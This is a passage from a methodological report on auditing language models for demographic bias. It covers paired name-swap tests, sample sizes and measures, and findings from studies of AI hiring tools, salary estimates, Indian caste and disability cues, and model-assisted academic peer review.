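(1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √(*d* − *g*²))² / *g*²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists. With 5.8 percent of pairs discordant, as for GPT-3.5-turbo, detecting a one-point gap takes about 4,500 pairs, a two-point gap about 1,100, and a half-point gap about 18,000. A test with 500 pairs would miss a gap of 2.1 points, the size Kline and colleagues found among human employers, roughly half the time, so a result of "no significant bias" from such a small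 test is weak evidence that there is no gap of that size.

The discordant share isn't known in advance. Across the fourteen models, it ranged from 2.3 to 15.2 percent, so detecting a one-point gap would take from about 1,800 to 11,900 pairs. A pilot with a few hundred pairs gives a rough estimate of the share to put into the formula or a statistics program such as Stata. Strong clustering or a correction for multiple tests raises the number of pairs needed.

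### Choosing a measure for the output

Other outputs need other measures.

| Output | Measure | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Gap, and discordant pairs in each direction | McNemar's test |
| Grade, review score or salary | Average difference within pairs, and how much it varies | Paired t-test or Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Ranking or shortlist | People who enter or leave the shortlist, and places moved | McNemar's test for the shortlist, Wilcoxon test for places |
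| Moderation decision | False-positive gap, and gap in missed harmful posts | McNemar's test |
| Generated text | Difference in the share of certain kinds of words | Paired t-test |
| Real selection rates by group | Impact ratio and gap | Fisher's exact test |

**Scores.** For grades and review scores, the tester subtracts one version's score from the other's, averages the differences, and calculates a confidence interval for the average. The tester also checks the individual differences, because they can cancel out in the average. Roy and colleagues compared Indian surnames from constitutionally protected castes and tribes with other surnames, and found no significant overall difference. But one model gave the same weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, from the protected group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers looked for such examples after the main analysis,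 and some large differences are likely to occur by chance among thousands of scores. Rerunning the pair many times would show whether the difference is stable.

A ranking can change even when scores barely do. In the example from Yashwant and colleagues, with five jobs and 100 candidates for each, adding identity cues changed the average score by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet candidates moved by an average of four to five places. Some of this movement may not be bias, because a model had rewritten the résumés, and small changes in wording can also reorder candidates whose scores are close.

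The rankings have a more serious problem. Each one included only candidates with the same set of cues. If the system took ten points off everyone with those cues, the order would stay the same and the ranking measures would not detect the penalty. In real use, these candidates compete with people who don't have the cues. A better test changes the cues for one candidate at a time and keeps the rest of the list the same. List position and ties also affect the results and need their own controls.

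**Moderation decisions.** The *false-positive gap* is the difference between groups in how often a system wrongly flags acceptable content. Measuring it requires posts that human reviewers have judged acceptable. If a system flags 70 of 1,000 such posts when they mention one group and 40 when they mention another, the gap is 3 percentage points. The test should also include harmful posts, because a system that never flags anything about a group has no false positives for that group but leaves it unprotected from abuse.

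**Generated text.** To measure warmth and agency, Keita and colleagues sorted the adjectives in each recommendation with a published dictionary and compared each category's share within pairs. The word "strong" appeared only in some of the male résumés, so a model that copied from the résumé would appear biased. They therefore removed the same words from both recommendations in a pair. Removing only each résumé's own words from its recommendation would have deleted "strong" from the male version but could have left it in the female one. Word counts are easy to reproduce, but they can miss differences in tone or emphasis that don't depend on particular adjectives.

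The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a system selects 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, the ratio is 20/30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination.

The ratio depends strongly on how selective the process is. A gap of 2.1 points gives a ratio of 0.96 if the favoured group's rate is 50 percent, but 0.79 if it is 10 percent. Kline and colleagues measured contact rates of 23.0 and 25.1 percent, a ratio of 0.92, so the clear discrimination in their experiment would pass the four-fifths rule. The rule is a rough screen for large disparities in real selection rates, but it is too blunt to use alone in a paired test.

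### Replaying inputs and monitoring outcomes

A paired test reruns inputs with cues changed, so it can show that a cue caused a change in the output. The tester assigns the cues and does not need to know which group any real applicant belongs to. But the test covers only the cues the tester changes. If the system marks people down for gaps in employment, and women have more such gaps, swapping names will not reveal the disadvantage to women. The test also does not measure what recruiters do with the model's answers.

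Monitoring means recording real outcomes and comparing them by group. It captures the combined effect of all cues, requirements and human decisions, and it can reveal a change after a software update. Yashwant and colleagues recommend it as a complement to their own test, because artificial résumés can show that a system responds to identity but not how much this affects real applicants. However, monitoring can't isolate a cause. One group may have a lower selection rate because the system is biased or because its applicants had less relevant experience. Equal rates can also hide bias if the group that the system marks down has stronger applicants.

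Monitoring also requires demographic information that many organisations lack. An employer can ask applicants for their race and gender, but some will decline to answer. A platform usually doesn't know the race or gender of the people who post on it. Organisations often infer the group from the name instead, but this is much less reliable than choosing a few distinctive names for a test. As *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) points out, Black and white American parents often choose the same names, and many Chinese names no longer indicate gender when written in the Latin alphabet.

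Errors in the inferred groups tend to make a gap look smaller. Suppose a system selects 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of the same size, and the software misclassifies a random quarter of each group as the other. The measured rates become 27.5 and 22.5 percent. The gap halves from 10 points to 5, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule.

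Using a language model to classify people by name adds another problem, because the model may decline to label an ambiguous name. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compared three language models with seven older tools, partly on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race. A model that labels only the easy names appears very accurate, but the statistics then leave out everyone with an ambiguous name. If the system being tested treats those people differently, the measured gap will be wrong, and the usual correction based on a single table of error rates can't fix it. An organisation that relies on inferred groups should at least report how many people the software left out and check its labels against a sample of people who have stated their own group.

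## Hiring: screening decisions, pay estimates and candidate descriptions

An employer can use a model at several stages between receiving an application and making an offer. The information the model receives and the form of its answer change between stages.

| Step | What the model produces | Identity cues it can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A ranking of stored résumés for a job | Everything in the stored text |
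| Scoring | A number for each applicant | Name, pronouns, affiliations, wording of the résumé |
| Screening | Yes or no to an interview | The same, plus answers from the application form |
| Pay | A salary | The same |
| Description | A summary or recommendation | The same, though the next reader may get only the summary |

Some hiring systems remove some identity cues early on. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) describes a résumé parser that masks personal information and standardises the format before other models read the résumé. Those models don't receive the name, although a college or club may still hint at the applicant's background. Nearly all the experiments below keep the name or another identity cue.

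### Retrieval and scoring

An employer with thousands of résumés on file may first use software to search them. An embedding model turns each résumé and the job description into a list of numbers, and the software ranks the résumés by how closely their numbers match the job description's. If the text includes the applicant's name, the name affects the numbers, and applicants ranked too low are not considered further.

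Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models. According to Keita and colleagues, the models favoured female-associated names in 11.1 percent of cases, so male-associated names did at least as well in the rest. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) lists the same work among studies in which white-associated names often ranked above Black-associated ones. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. It gave women higher scores, the opposite of the earlier gender result, and gave Black men lower ones.

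Later work has mostly confirmed the preference for women when a chat model does the scoring. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) summarises two examples. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that seven of ten models had a significant bias against men in at least one industry, and Rozado (2026) found a preference for women in nearly all of 22 models, across 70 professions. The lower scores for Black men are harder to check. The newer models in the audit described below show no penalty for Black names overall, but the published figures do not separate Black men from Black women. These later tests also used chat models, so they do not show whether the results for retrieval have changed.

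Hoffstedde and colleagues tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold only about 11 percent of management positions. They took 60 real, anonymised American résumés from finance and healthcare and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them in the standard Japanese format, the *rirekisho*. They presented each résumé under twelve male and twelve female first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models scored the applicants from 1 to 10 for jobs as a finance manager, secretary, doctor or nurse, with all instructions in Japanese.

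Female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Since the scores were whole numbers, that is equivalent to one extra point for about one woman in six. The preference was strongest in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant difference. The preference appeared for all four jobs and in a separate score for fit with Japanese workplace culture. Men should have done better on that score if the models had simply reproduced the pattern in Japanese management. However, the careers were still American and the study included no Japanese-made model, so this is mainly a test of the application's language and format.

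### The fourteen-model audit

Gao and colleagues tested the yes-or-no step with 6,007 real postings for entry-level jobs in the US, chosen to match the mix of large employers in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. Four name swaps for each complete posting produced 24,024 pairs for comparing race. Crossing race with gender produced 48,048 pairs for comparing gender, each with a man and a woman of the same race.

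In the table, positive gaps favour white or male names, negative gaps favour Black or female names, and "ns" marks a gap that is not statistically significant. The share of yes answers comes from the race test.

| Model | Release | Yes answers | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (ns) | −5.80 |
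| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (ns) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (ns) |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (ns) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | no data |
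| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (ns) | +0.11 (ns) |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, is also the only one that significantly favoured white or male names. Every later model either favoured Black names or showed no significant racial gap, and each either favoured female names or showed no significant gender gap. Three of the smaller gaps (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) are no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, a year too early, but this does not affect the pattern.

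The practical size of a gap depends on the model's overall acceptance rate. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91 percent of applicants, so its gap affected few people, but applicants with Black names were about a quarter more likely to be rejected than those with white names. Claude 3 Haiku accepted only 25 percent. Its gender gap of 5.80 points implies that it accepted roughly 28 percent of women and 22 percent of men, an impact ratio of about 0.79. By this measure, the largest disparity in the audit is against men, with a ratio just below the four-fifths threshold.

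GPT-5.4-mini had almost no gap on either axis, but its answers sometimes changed with the name. In 1,775 of the race pairs, or 7.4 percent, the two applicants received different decisions, 871 favoring one race and 904 the other. The share was lower for GPT-3.5-turbo, at 5.8 percent. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs, which the audit did not measure.

GPT-oss-120b approved 13 percent of applicants in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although the instructions were the same. This difference makes the model's race and gender gaps hard to compare, and Gao and colleagues don't explain it.

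### Why the direction changed

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the change. Under their hypothesis, models learn a preference for white applicants from their training text, developers' early corrections went too far and made models favour minority names, and better methods later brought them close to neutral. The three smaller or cheaper OpenAI models in the audit fit this account, with race gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 in order of release.

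Age explains other results less well. GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, so models are not generally moving towards neutrality. Meta released its two Llama models only four months apart, but the larger has a race gap of −0.16 and the smaller has one of −3.01, which suggests that size or some other difference matters as well as age.

Gao and colleagues also report that race and gender gaps are correlated across models, and take this as a sign of a common cause in post-training. The correlation calculated from their tables is about 0.3 for the thirteen models with both results, but removing just one model, GPT-3.5-turbo, changes it to about −0.1.

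Even GPT-3.5 does not favour men in every task. When Wang and colleagues had models score résumés, GPT-3.5 was one of two models that showed a significant bias in all three industries, and Hoffstedde and colleagues describe the bias in that study as against men. The reversal may therefore depend on the task as well as the model's generation.

Other models have also shown a preference for men. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) asked several mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get the interview for each of 332,044 online job postings. Most models tended to choose the man, especially for better-paid jobs, and the choices followed traditional stereotypes about men's and women's work. Because the candidates were defined as equally qualified, the models had little besides gender and the job to base their choices on, whereas in the audit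 by Gao and colleagues each applicant had a full profile and got a separate decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found bias in the opposite direction after adding realistic context to the prompt, with gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

### Pay estimates

An identity cue can change a yes-or-no screening decision only for applicants near the borderline, but it can change the salary estimate for every applicant, because a salary can shift without crossing a threshold.

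Keita and colleagues studied this with 2,484 anonymised résumés. They made twelve versions of each, one male and one female for Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and white applicants. They tested five older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training, giving ten combinations of model and role.

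In all ten combinations, the male versions received higher salary estimates on average, by $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98 to 2.82 percent. The supposed fairness training did little to reduce the gap. When the models considered the entire profile, the senior role narrowed the gap significantly only for GPT-3.5, by $321. Telling the models to estimate the salary "based on the name only" widened the gap in eight of the ten combinations, although the models still received the whole résumé. That instruction may have encouraged them to use the name, so it is more a stress test than a realistic use.

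The male and female versions also differed in wording, as in the "technical lead" and "people manager" example. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the name, the researchers mixed the parts of 300 résumés, using four of the models. Some versions combined a woman's name, honorific and pronouns (the *identity header*) with the male-coded wording, and others did the reverse. The next table shows how much each part raised the estimate when the other stayed the same.

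| Model | Recruiter: male header | Recruiter: male-coded wording | Senior expert: male header | Senior expert: male-coded wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (ns) | +1.03% | −0.19% (ns) | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45% (ns) | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47% (ns) | +2.85% |

The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, and the male header raised it in four. In those four, the header accounted for about a third to three fifths of the total difference. The header's effect is clearer evidence of identity-triggered bias than the wording's, because different wording can also describe a different job.

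The results for race were much less consistent. With the ordinary recruiter and the full profile, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama. Asian versions ranked highest on average, while white and Native American versions ranked lowest. But each group's résumés also listed different affiliations, and the models often failed to identify which group the white and Native American versions were meant to represent. The ranking may partly reflect those affiliations, or how clearly a résumé suggested a minority background.

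### How a model can favour women in screening and men in pay

The preference for women in screening and the higher pay for men come from different studies, so differences in the models or résumés could explain the contrasting results. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, largely rule this out by asking the same models about both hiring and pay for the same 120 résumés. They used seven models from around 2023, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and three sizes of Llama 2. The résumés had typically male or female names in one set of tests and gender-neutral names followed by pronouns in the other. Each model had to rate the candidate's qualifications, decide whether to hire them, and set their total pay.

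Across all models, women were 14.5 percent more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and they generally got higher ratings for their qualifications. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average. Averaged across all industries, the difference was under three cents on the dollar. The largest gap was in Mistral's offers in consulting, where women were offered 89 cents for every dollar offered to men.

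The researchers sent the three questions separately, so the model set a salary without any record of its hiring decision. The two answers didn't have to be consistent, and each could reflect different patterns in the training text. Text about salaries reflects real pay, and women working full time in the US earned 84 cents for every dollar paid to men in 2024. A model that produces a typical salary for someone like the applicant can reproduce some of that gap. Text about who deserves a job also contains stereotypes, but it includes many warnings against discrimination.

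Post-training may push the answers further apart. A developer looking for discrimination will probably check hiring decisions, because a rejection is easy to recognise as a possible problem. An offer of $79,000 to a woman looks like a problem only when someone compares it with an offer of $81,000 to an otherwise identical man. Gerszberg and colleagues speculate that a model may overcompensate when a question seems likely to expose bias. Neither they nor Keita and colleagues tested these explanations. But gender-coded wording cannot be the main reason, because Gerszberg and colleagues changed only names or pronouns.

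An employer that used such a model for both steps would reject some men because of their gender and underpay the women it hired, so the two preferences would harm different people rather than cancel out.

### Summaries and recommendations

A recruiter may read a model's summary instead of the résumé, and the applicant's name may have influenced the wording even if the summary leaves it out. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with 1,073 artificial résumés, built from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of real jobs and matched to current job postings. They gave each résumé eight names, for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries, each with three factual sentences and a fourth about how well the applicant suited the job.

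The summaries gave almost no direct sign of identity. Only 0.4 percent included the first name, and none included the surname or a gendered pronoun. The factual sentences barely changed with the name. The differences were mainly in the fourth sentence, and mostly in the three open models, where a minority of these sentences changed considerably. For a chief executive's résumé under an Asian woman's name, Llama's summary included "the ability to direct staff". Under a Black man's name, it included "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", which presents the work as something the applicant has done rather than something the applicant is able to do.

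To see whether this matters, the researchers had two models, Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, score the applicants from 1 to 10. When the models read the original résumés, they consistently scored some racial groups higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, the group differences became negligible, but individual applicants' scores varied more with the name. With a pass mark of 6, swapping one name for another reversed Gemma's decision in 2.9 percent of comparisons based on the résumé, 4.4 percent of those based on the full summary and 10.2 percent of those based on the fourth sentence. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 5.6, 4.4 and 8.8 percent.

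Most of this instability is not specific to identity. Between 72 and 88 percent of the cases that changed a lot when the name changed also changed a lot when the researchers repeated the test with the same name. These were mostly summaries that almost any disturbance could alter. Identity still seems to play some part, because switching between names from different racial groups generally produced large changes more often than switching between names from the same group. An applicant whose score drops has reason to complain whether or not identity caused it, and comparing group averages would not reveal the drop.

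Keita and colleagues found a more regular pattern in short written recommendations. In every combination of model and role, the share of warm adjectives was 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points higher in the female versions, and the share of adjectives suggesting agency was 0.33 to 2.09 points higher in the male versions. Much of this came from the models repeating words from the résumés. After the researchers removed words that appeared in only one of the two résumés, the differences for the ordinary recruiter shrank to between 0 and 1.26 points for warmth and between 0.01 and 0.53 points for agency.

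The experiment that mixed headers and wording gave a similar result. With the wording held constant, a male header significantly changed the share of warm or agentic adjectives in only one of 16 tests, where it lowered agency. So these models mostly repeated the gendered language they received and added little. That can still disadvantage an applicant whose résumé or reference letter describes her as "understanding" when a male colleague's describes him as "decisive".

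The models also suggested ten suitable jobs for each applicant. The first suggestion was a managerial job more often for the male versions, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. The résumés' wording may explain this difference too, because phrases such as "senior manager" appeared only in the male versions.

### Caste and region in India

American racial categories don't cover some of the main grounds for discrimination in other countries, such as caste in India. Caste is a hereditary social ranking that surnames can indicate. Roy and colleagues found that surnames from protected castes and tribes had no significant overall effect on résumé scores. *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) tested a later step in hiring, the evaluation of interview transcripts. Neither the caste nor the region suggested by an Indian candidate's name significantly affected any of the four scores,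 including hireability. However, according to Roy and colleagues, Zaveri and Shah (2025) found that models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often.

Models can strongly associate identity with occupation without applying that association to a detailed résumé. The four models Roy and colleagues tested showed no significant caste effect when scoring applicants. But when the models were asked to invent names for people in various occupations, only 8 to 11 percent of those people had surnames from the protected groups, which make up about 29 percent of the population. Fewer than 1 in 400 of the invented orthopaedic surgeons had a woman's name.

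Finding no name effect of one kind did not rule out other kinds. In tests with names typical of American racial and ethnic groups, Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences between groups, while the other three models showed none. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names.

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) found much larger differences. In its prompts, a software engineer or new graduate in India, rather than an employer, asks the model what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what to charge as a freelancer. The prompts explicitly state one fact about the person's identity, such as caste, religion, home region or disability. The researchers tested nine recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the Indian model Sarvam 105B, with 39,150 prompts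 in English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

Pay estimates for otherwise identical people differed by 20.2 percent on average. On this measure, estimates of 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees differ by 20 percent. The average ranged from 8.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9 percent for Sarvam 105B. For caste alone, in English, the range was about 8 to 38 percent, and for region it was about 8 to 40 percent.

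These numbers measure the size of each difference but not its direction. If a model gives one caste more in half the prompts and less in the other half, the differences add up instead of cancelling out, and so does random variation. Nair and colleagues therefore scored how consistently each model ranked identities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, at 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish. Sarvam 105B and DeepSeek V3.2, which had the largest differences, scored about 0.11 to 0.12. Their rankings of identities also changed almost completely when the researchers rephrased the question, so much of their 30 to 40 percent is probably instability rather than a steady preference for certain groups.

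The most consistent differences concerned disability and location. People who mentioned an intellectual disability often got lower figures than people who said they had none. Freelancers often got advice to charge big-city customers more than village customers, which might reflect an assumption about what each can afford.

The Indian results can therefore all be correct. The prompts in *RupeeBias* state the caste, whereas a surname only suggests it. A résumé or interview transcript also gives the model a lot to assess, while a question about fair pay has no definite answer, so the label has more room to influence the figure.

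### Disability

Disability rarely shows in a name, so most audits miss it. Yet a review of hiring experiments by Lippens and colleagues (2023), cited by Keita and colleagues, found that human employers discriminated against disabled candidates at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

A model may receive an applicant's disability status from the voluntary questionnaire that many employers attach to applications. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave models candidates with the same gender, race, qualifications and experience, for jobs such as cashier and software developer. The models consistently favoured candidates who declared no disability. They were less likely to select candidates who declined to answer, so applicants cannot avoid the penalty by keeping the matter private. Employers collect these answers to monitor fairness,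 and a screening model does not need them.

Removing the questionnaire doesn't remove every sign of a disability. Glazko and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it listed awards related to disability, even though an award is normally an advantage. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) warns that a model can infer a disability from other details, and describes disability bias in hiring tools as underexamined. The evidence so far consistently shows a disadvantage for disabled candidates, while the results for race and gender are mixed, but it comes from far fewer tests.

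### Why one audit cannot cover all hiring tools

The conflicting directions of bias are easier to understand when only one element changes at a time. With the same postings and instructions, replacing GPT-3.5-turbo with Llama 3.1 8B changed a 2.12-point gap favouring white names into a 3.01-point gap favouring Black names. With the same models and résumés, asking about pay instead of hiring usually turned an advantage for women into one for men. Male-coded wording significantly affected GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates, while a male name and pronouns did not.

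A single test can give a misleading picture of a model's bias. GPT-5.4-mini did well in the fourteen-model audit, which used American names and yes-or-no decisions, and an employer who read only that audit could conclude that the model ignores race and gender. In the Indian pay questions, however, its figures for otherwise identical people differed by 28.5 percent on average, the third-largest difference among nine models, though some of that difference is instability.

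A supplier's statement that its hiring tool has passed a bias audit is informative only if it names the model version, the question the model was given and the identity cues that were tested. If the supplier later switches to a newer model, or starts using the old one to suggest salaries as well, the earlier result no longer covers the tool.

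## Academic peer review: university prestige, seniority and gender

Journals and conferences normally ask other researchers to judge a paper before publishing it. Reviewers know who the authors are in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. Most economics journals use single-blind review, according to *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), while the large AI conferences use double-blind review.

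### Where models enter reviewing

Editors can ask a model to summarise reviews or to advise on desk rejection, which means rejecting a paper without sending it to reviewers. Reviewers can ask a model to draft a review or suggest a score. The experiments below mostly test scores and recommendations to reject.

AAAI, a large AI conference, officially used a language model to help review papers for its 2026 meeting. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer, but the senior committee members who decided which papers advanced could read them. In a survey, 13.8 percent of responding committee members said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper.

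Other conferences allow reviewers less use of language models. ICML split its 2026 reviewing between two policies. One bans models, and the other lets reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to list strengths and weaknesses or write the review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken the rules they had agreed to. ICLR, another large AI conference, required people to disclose any use. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by the detection company Pangram Labs that models wrote about 21 percent of ICLR's 2026 reviews entirely. Much of the use is therefore informal, and nobody checks what reviewers paste into the model.

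At a single-blind journal, the text given to a model can easily include the title page. At a double-blind conference, the reviewer's copy has no names, but the authors may still be easy to identify. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,726 ICLR 2026 submissions that had received a decision and found that 38 percent had appeared as public preprints before reviewing began. A model could find such a preprint through web search, and even without search it may have seen the paper in training.

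Deleting the names from a published paper may not make a test blind, because a model may still identify who wrote it. In *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of ten articles from PNAS, a general science journal, without internet access. The titles and authors' names had entered its training text through earlier versions of the papers and press coverage. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts as well as remove the names, and then check that the model no longer recognised anyone.

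### Hard and soft ratings

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. They gave each version of a paper one invented author, either from one of eight stronger-ranked universities and institutes, such as MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua, or from one of eight weaker-ranked universities, such as Savannah State in the US, Rostock in Germany and Gondar in Ethiopia. Each institution had a male and a female author, so every paper had 16 versions from stronger-ranked institutions and 16 from weaker-ranked ones, which made 256 comparisons between the two groups.

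The model wrote its comments first and then an overall rating from 1 to 10. The *hard rating* is the single number it outputs when it always picks the likeliest next token. The *soft rating* is the average of all ten possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities:

soft rating = Σ *r* × *P*(*r*), for *r* = 1 to 10

Here *P*(*r*) is the probability of rating *r* once the comments are written. Suppose, with invented figures, that a paper from MIT has a 70 percent probability of a 6 and a 30 percent probability of a 7. Its hard rating is 6 and its soft rating is 6.30. If the same paper from Gondar has probabilities of 72 and 28 percent, its hard rating is still 6, but its soft rating is 6.28. The two versions tie on hard ratings, and the MIT version wins on soft ratings.

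Using soft ratings makes a large difference to the results. With Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, the stronger university won 4.3 percent of comparisons on accepted papers, the weaker one won 1.5 percent, and the rest were ties. On soft ratings, the stronger university won 68.6 percent and the weaker one 26.6 percent.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden bias and suggest that post-training may have made the final scores look neutral without removing the underlying preference. A simpler explanation is that the soft ratings mainly break ties, because a difference of 0.01 is enough for a win. Among the comparisons that were not ties, the stronger university won 74 percent on hard ratings and 72 percent on soft ones, so the preference is about equally lopsided on both measures.

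The other models show a similar pattern. Seven of the nine have both kinds of rating, and in all seven, the stronger university's share of untied comparisons on rejected papers was lower on soft ratings than on hard ones. If post-training had hidden the preference in the final scores, one would expect a higher share on soft ratings. The researchers did not compare any model before and after post-training, which would test this directly.

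The soft ratings are good evidence that the university shifts the model's probabilities in a consistent direction, but they don't show that the shift is large enough to matter. Judging that would require the average difference in points, and the published results give the number of wins instead. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for a score would usually not see a difference of 0.02. It could still change the rating of a paper whose probabilities are almost evenly split between two scores, or the order of papers if a conference ranked thousands of submissions by soft rating.

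### University, seniority and publication record

In further tests, the researchers described the author as a senior principal investigator or an undergraduate, and as having 100 publications in top venues or none. The table shows the hard ratings for accepted papers. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons won by the first group in the heading, then the percentage won by the second. The seniority and publication figures are for authors at a stronger university, and the gender figures are for authors at MIT.

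| Model | Stronger / weaker university | Senior / undergraduate | 100 / 0 publications | Man / woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 | 6.3 / 0.0 | 7.9 / 3.2 | 1.2 / 3.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 | 15.9 / 9.5 | 20.6 / 6.3 | 11.3 / 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 | 9.5 / 3.2 | 12.7 / 0.0 | 2.8 / 1.4 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 | 25.4 / 3.2 | 31.7 / 1.6 | 5.2 / 6.2 |
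| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 | 15.9 / 4.8 | 20.6 / 6.3 | 10.4 / 8.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 22.7 / 9.8 | 27.0 / 6.3 | 42.9 / 4.8 | 12.2 / 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 17.5 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 | 41.3 / 4.8 | 31.7 / 11.1 | 14.7 / 12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 | 23.8 / 6.3 | 42.9 / 0.0 | 7.8 / 10.0 |

All nine models favored the stronger university, and a separate test found the preference statistically significant in each. Four models favored men and five favored women. A long publication record had a larger effect than the university in every model, but the contrast was also extreme, with 100 top publications against none. According to the article's text, the longer record won at least 20 percent of comparisons in every model, but the article's detailed figures go as low as 6 percent.

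The university results mix prestige with nationality, because the authors' names matched the country of the university. A comparison of Cambridge with Lagos, for example, also compares an English name with a Nigerian one. But nationality can't explain everything. In all nine models, Tsinghua and Peking, with Chinese authors, won a larger share of their comparisons than any of the weaker universities did. In five models, Savannah State had the lowest share, although its authors had common American names. Savannah State is a historically Black university, so its result may reflect race as well as prestige.

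Some of the models' comments mentioned the university. QwQ-32B called an author's affiliation with Carnegie Mellon "a good sign", and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite raised a concern about "potential resource constraints" at the University of Lagos. In a few cases, QwQ-32B favored the weaker university. It commented that one paper from Savannah State might be the authors' first submission to a top venue, and rated it higher than the same paper from MIT.

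To test whether an author's university could change a decision, the researchers first had each model rate the papers with no author listed, and set an acceptance threshold to match ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7 percent. They then added an author and counted the papers that crossed the threshold. With QwQ-32B, adding an author from a stronger university turned 3.2 percent of acceptances into rejections and 21.4 percent of rejections into acceptances. For a weaker university, the figures were 7.9 and 17.5 percent.

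Most of this movement came from adding an author, regardless of university. Even adding an author from the weaker university pushed more papers up than down. The effect of prestige is the difference in results between the two universities, which is between four and five papers per hundred in each direction. In the smaller DeepSeek model, adding an author from either university mostly pushed papers down, but papers from the stronger university again did better. A test that only compares a famous university with the blind condition would mix the effect of prestige with the effect of adding an author.

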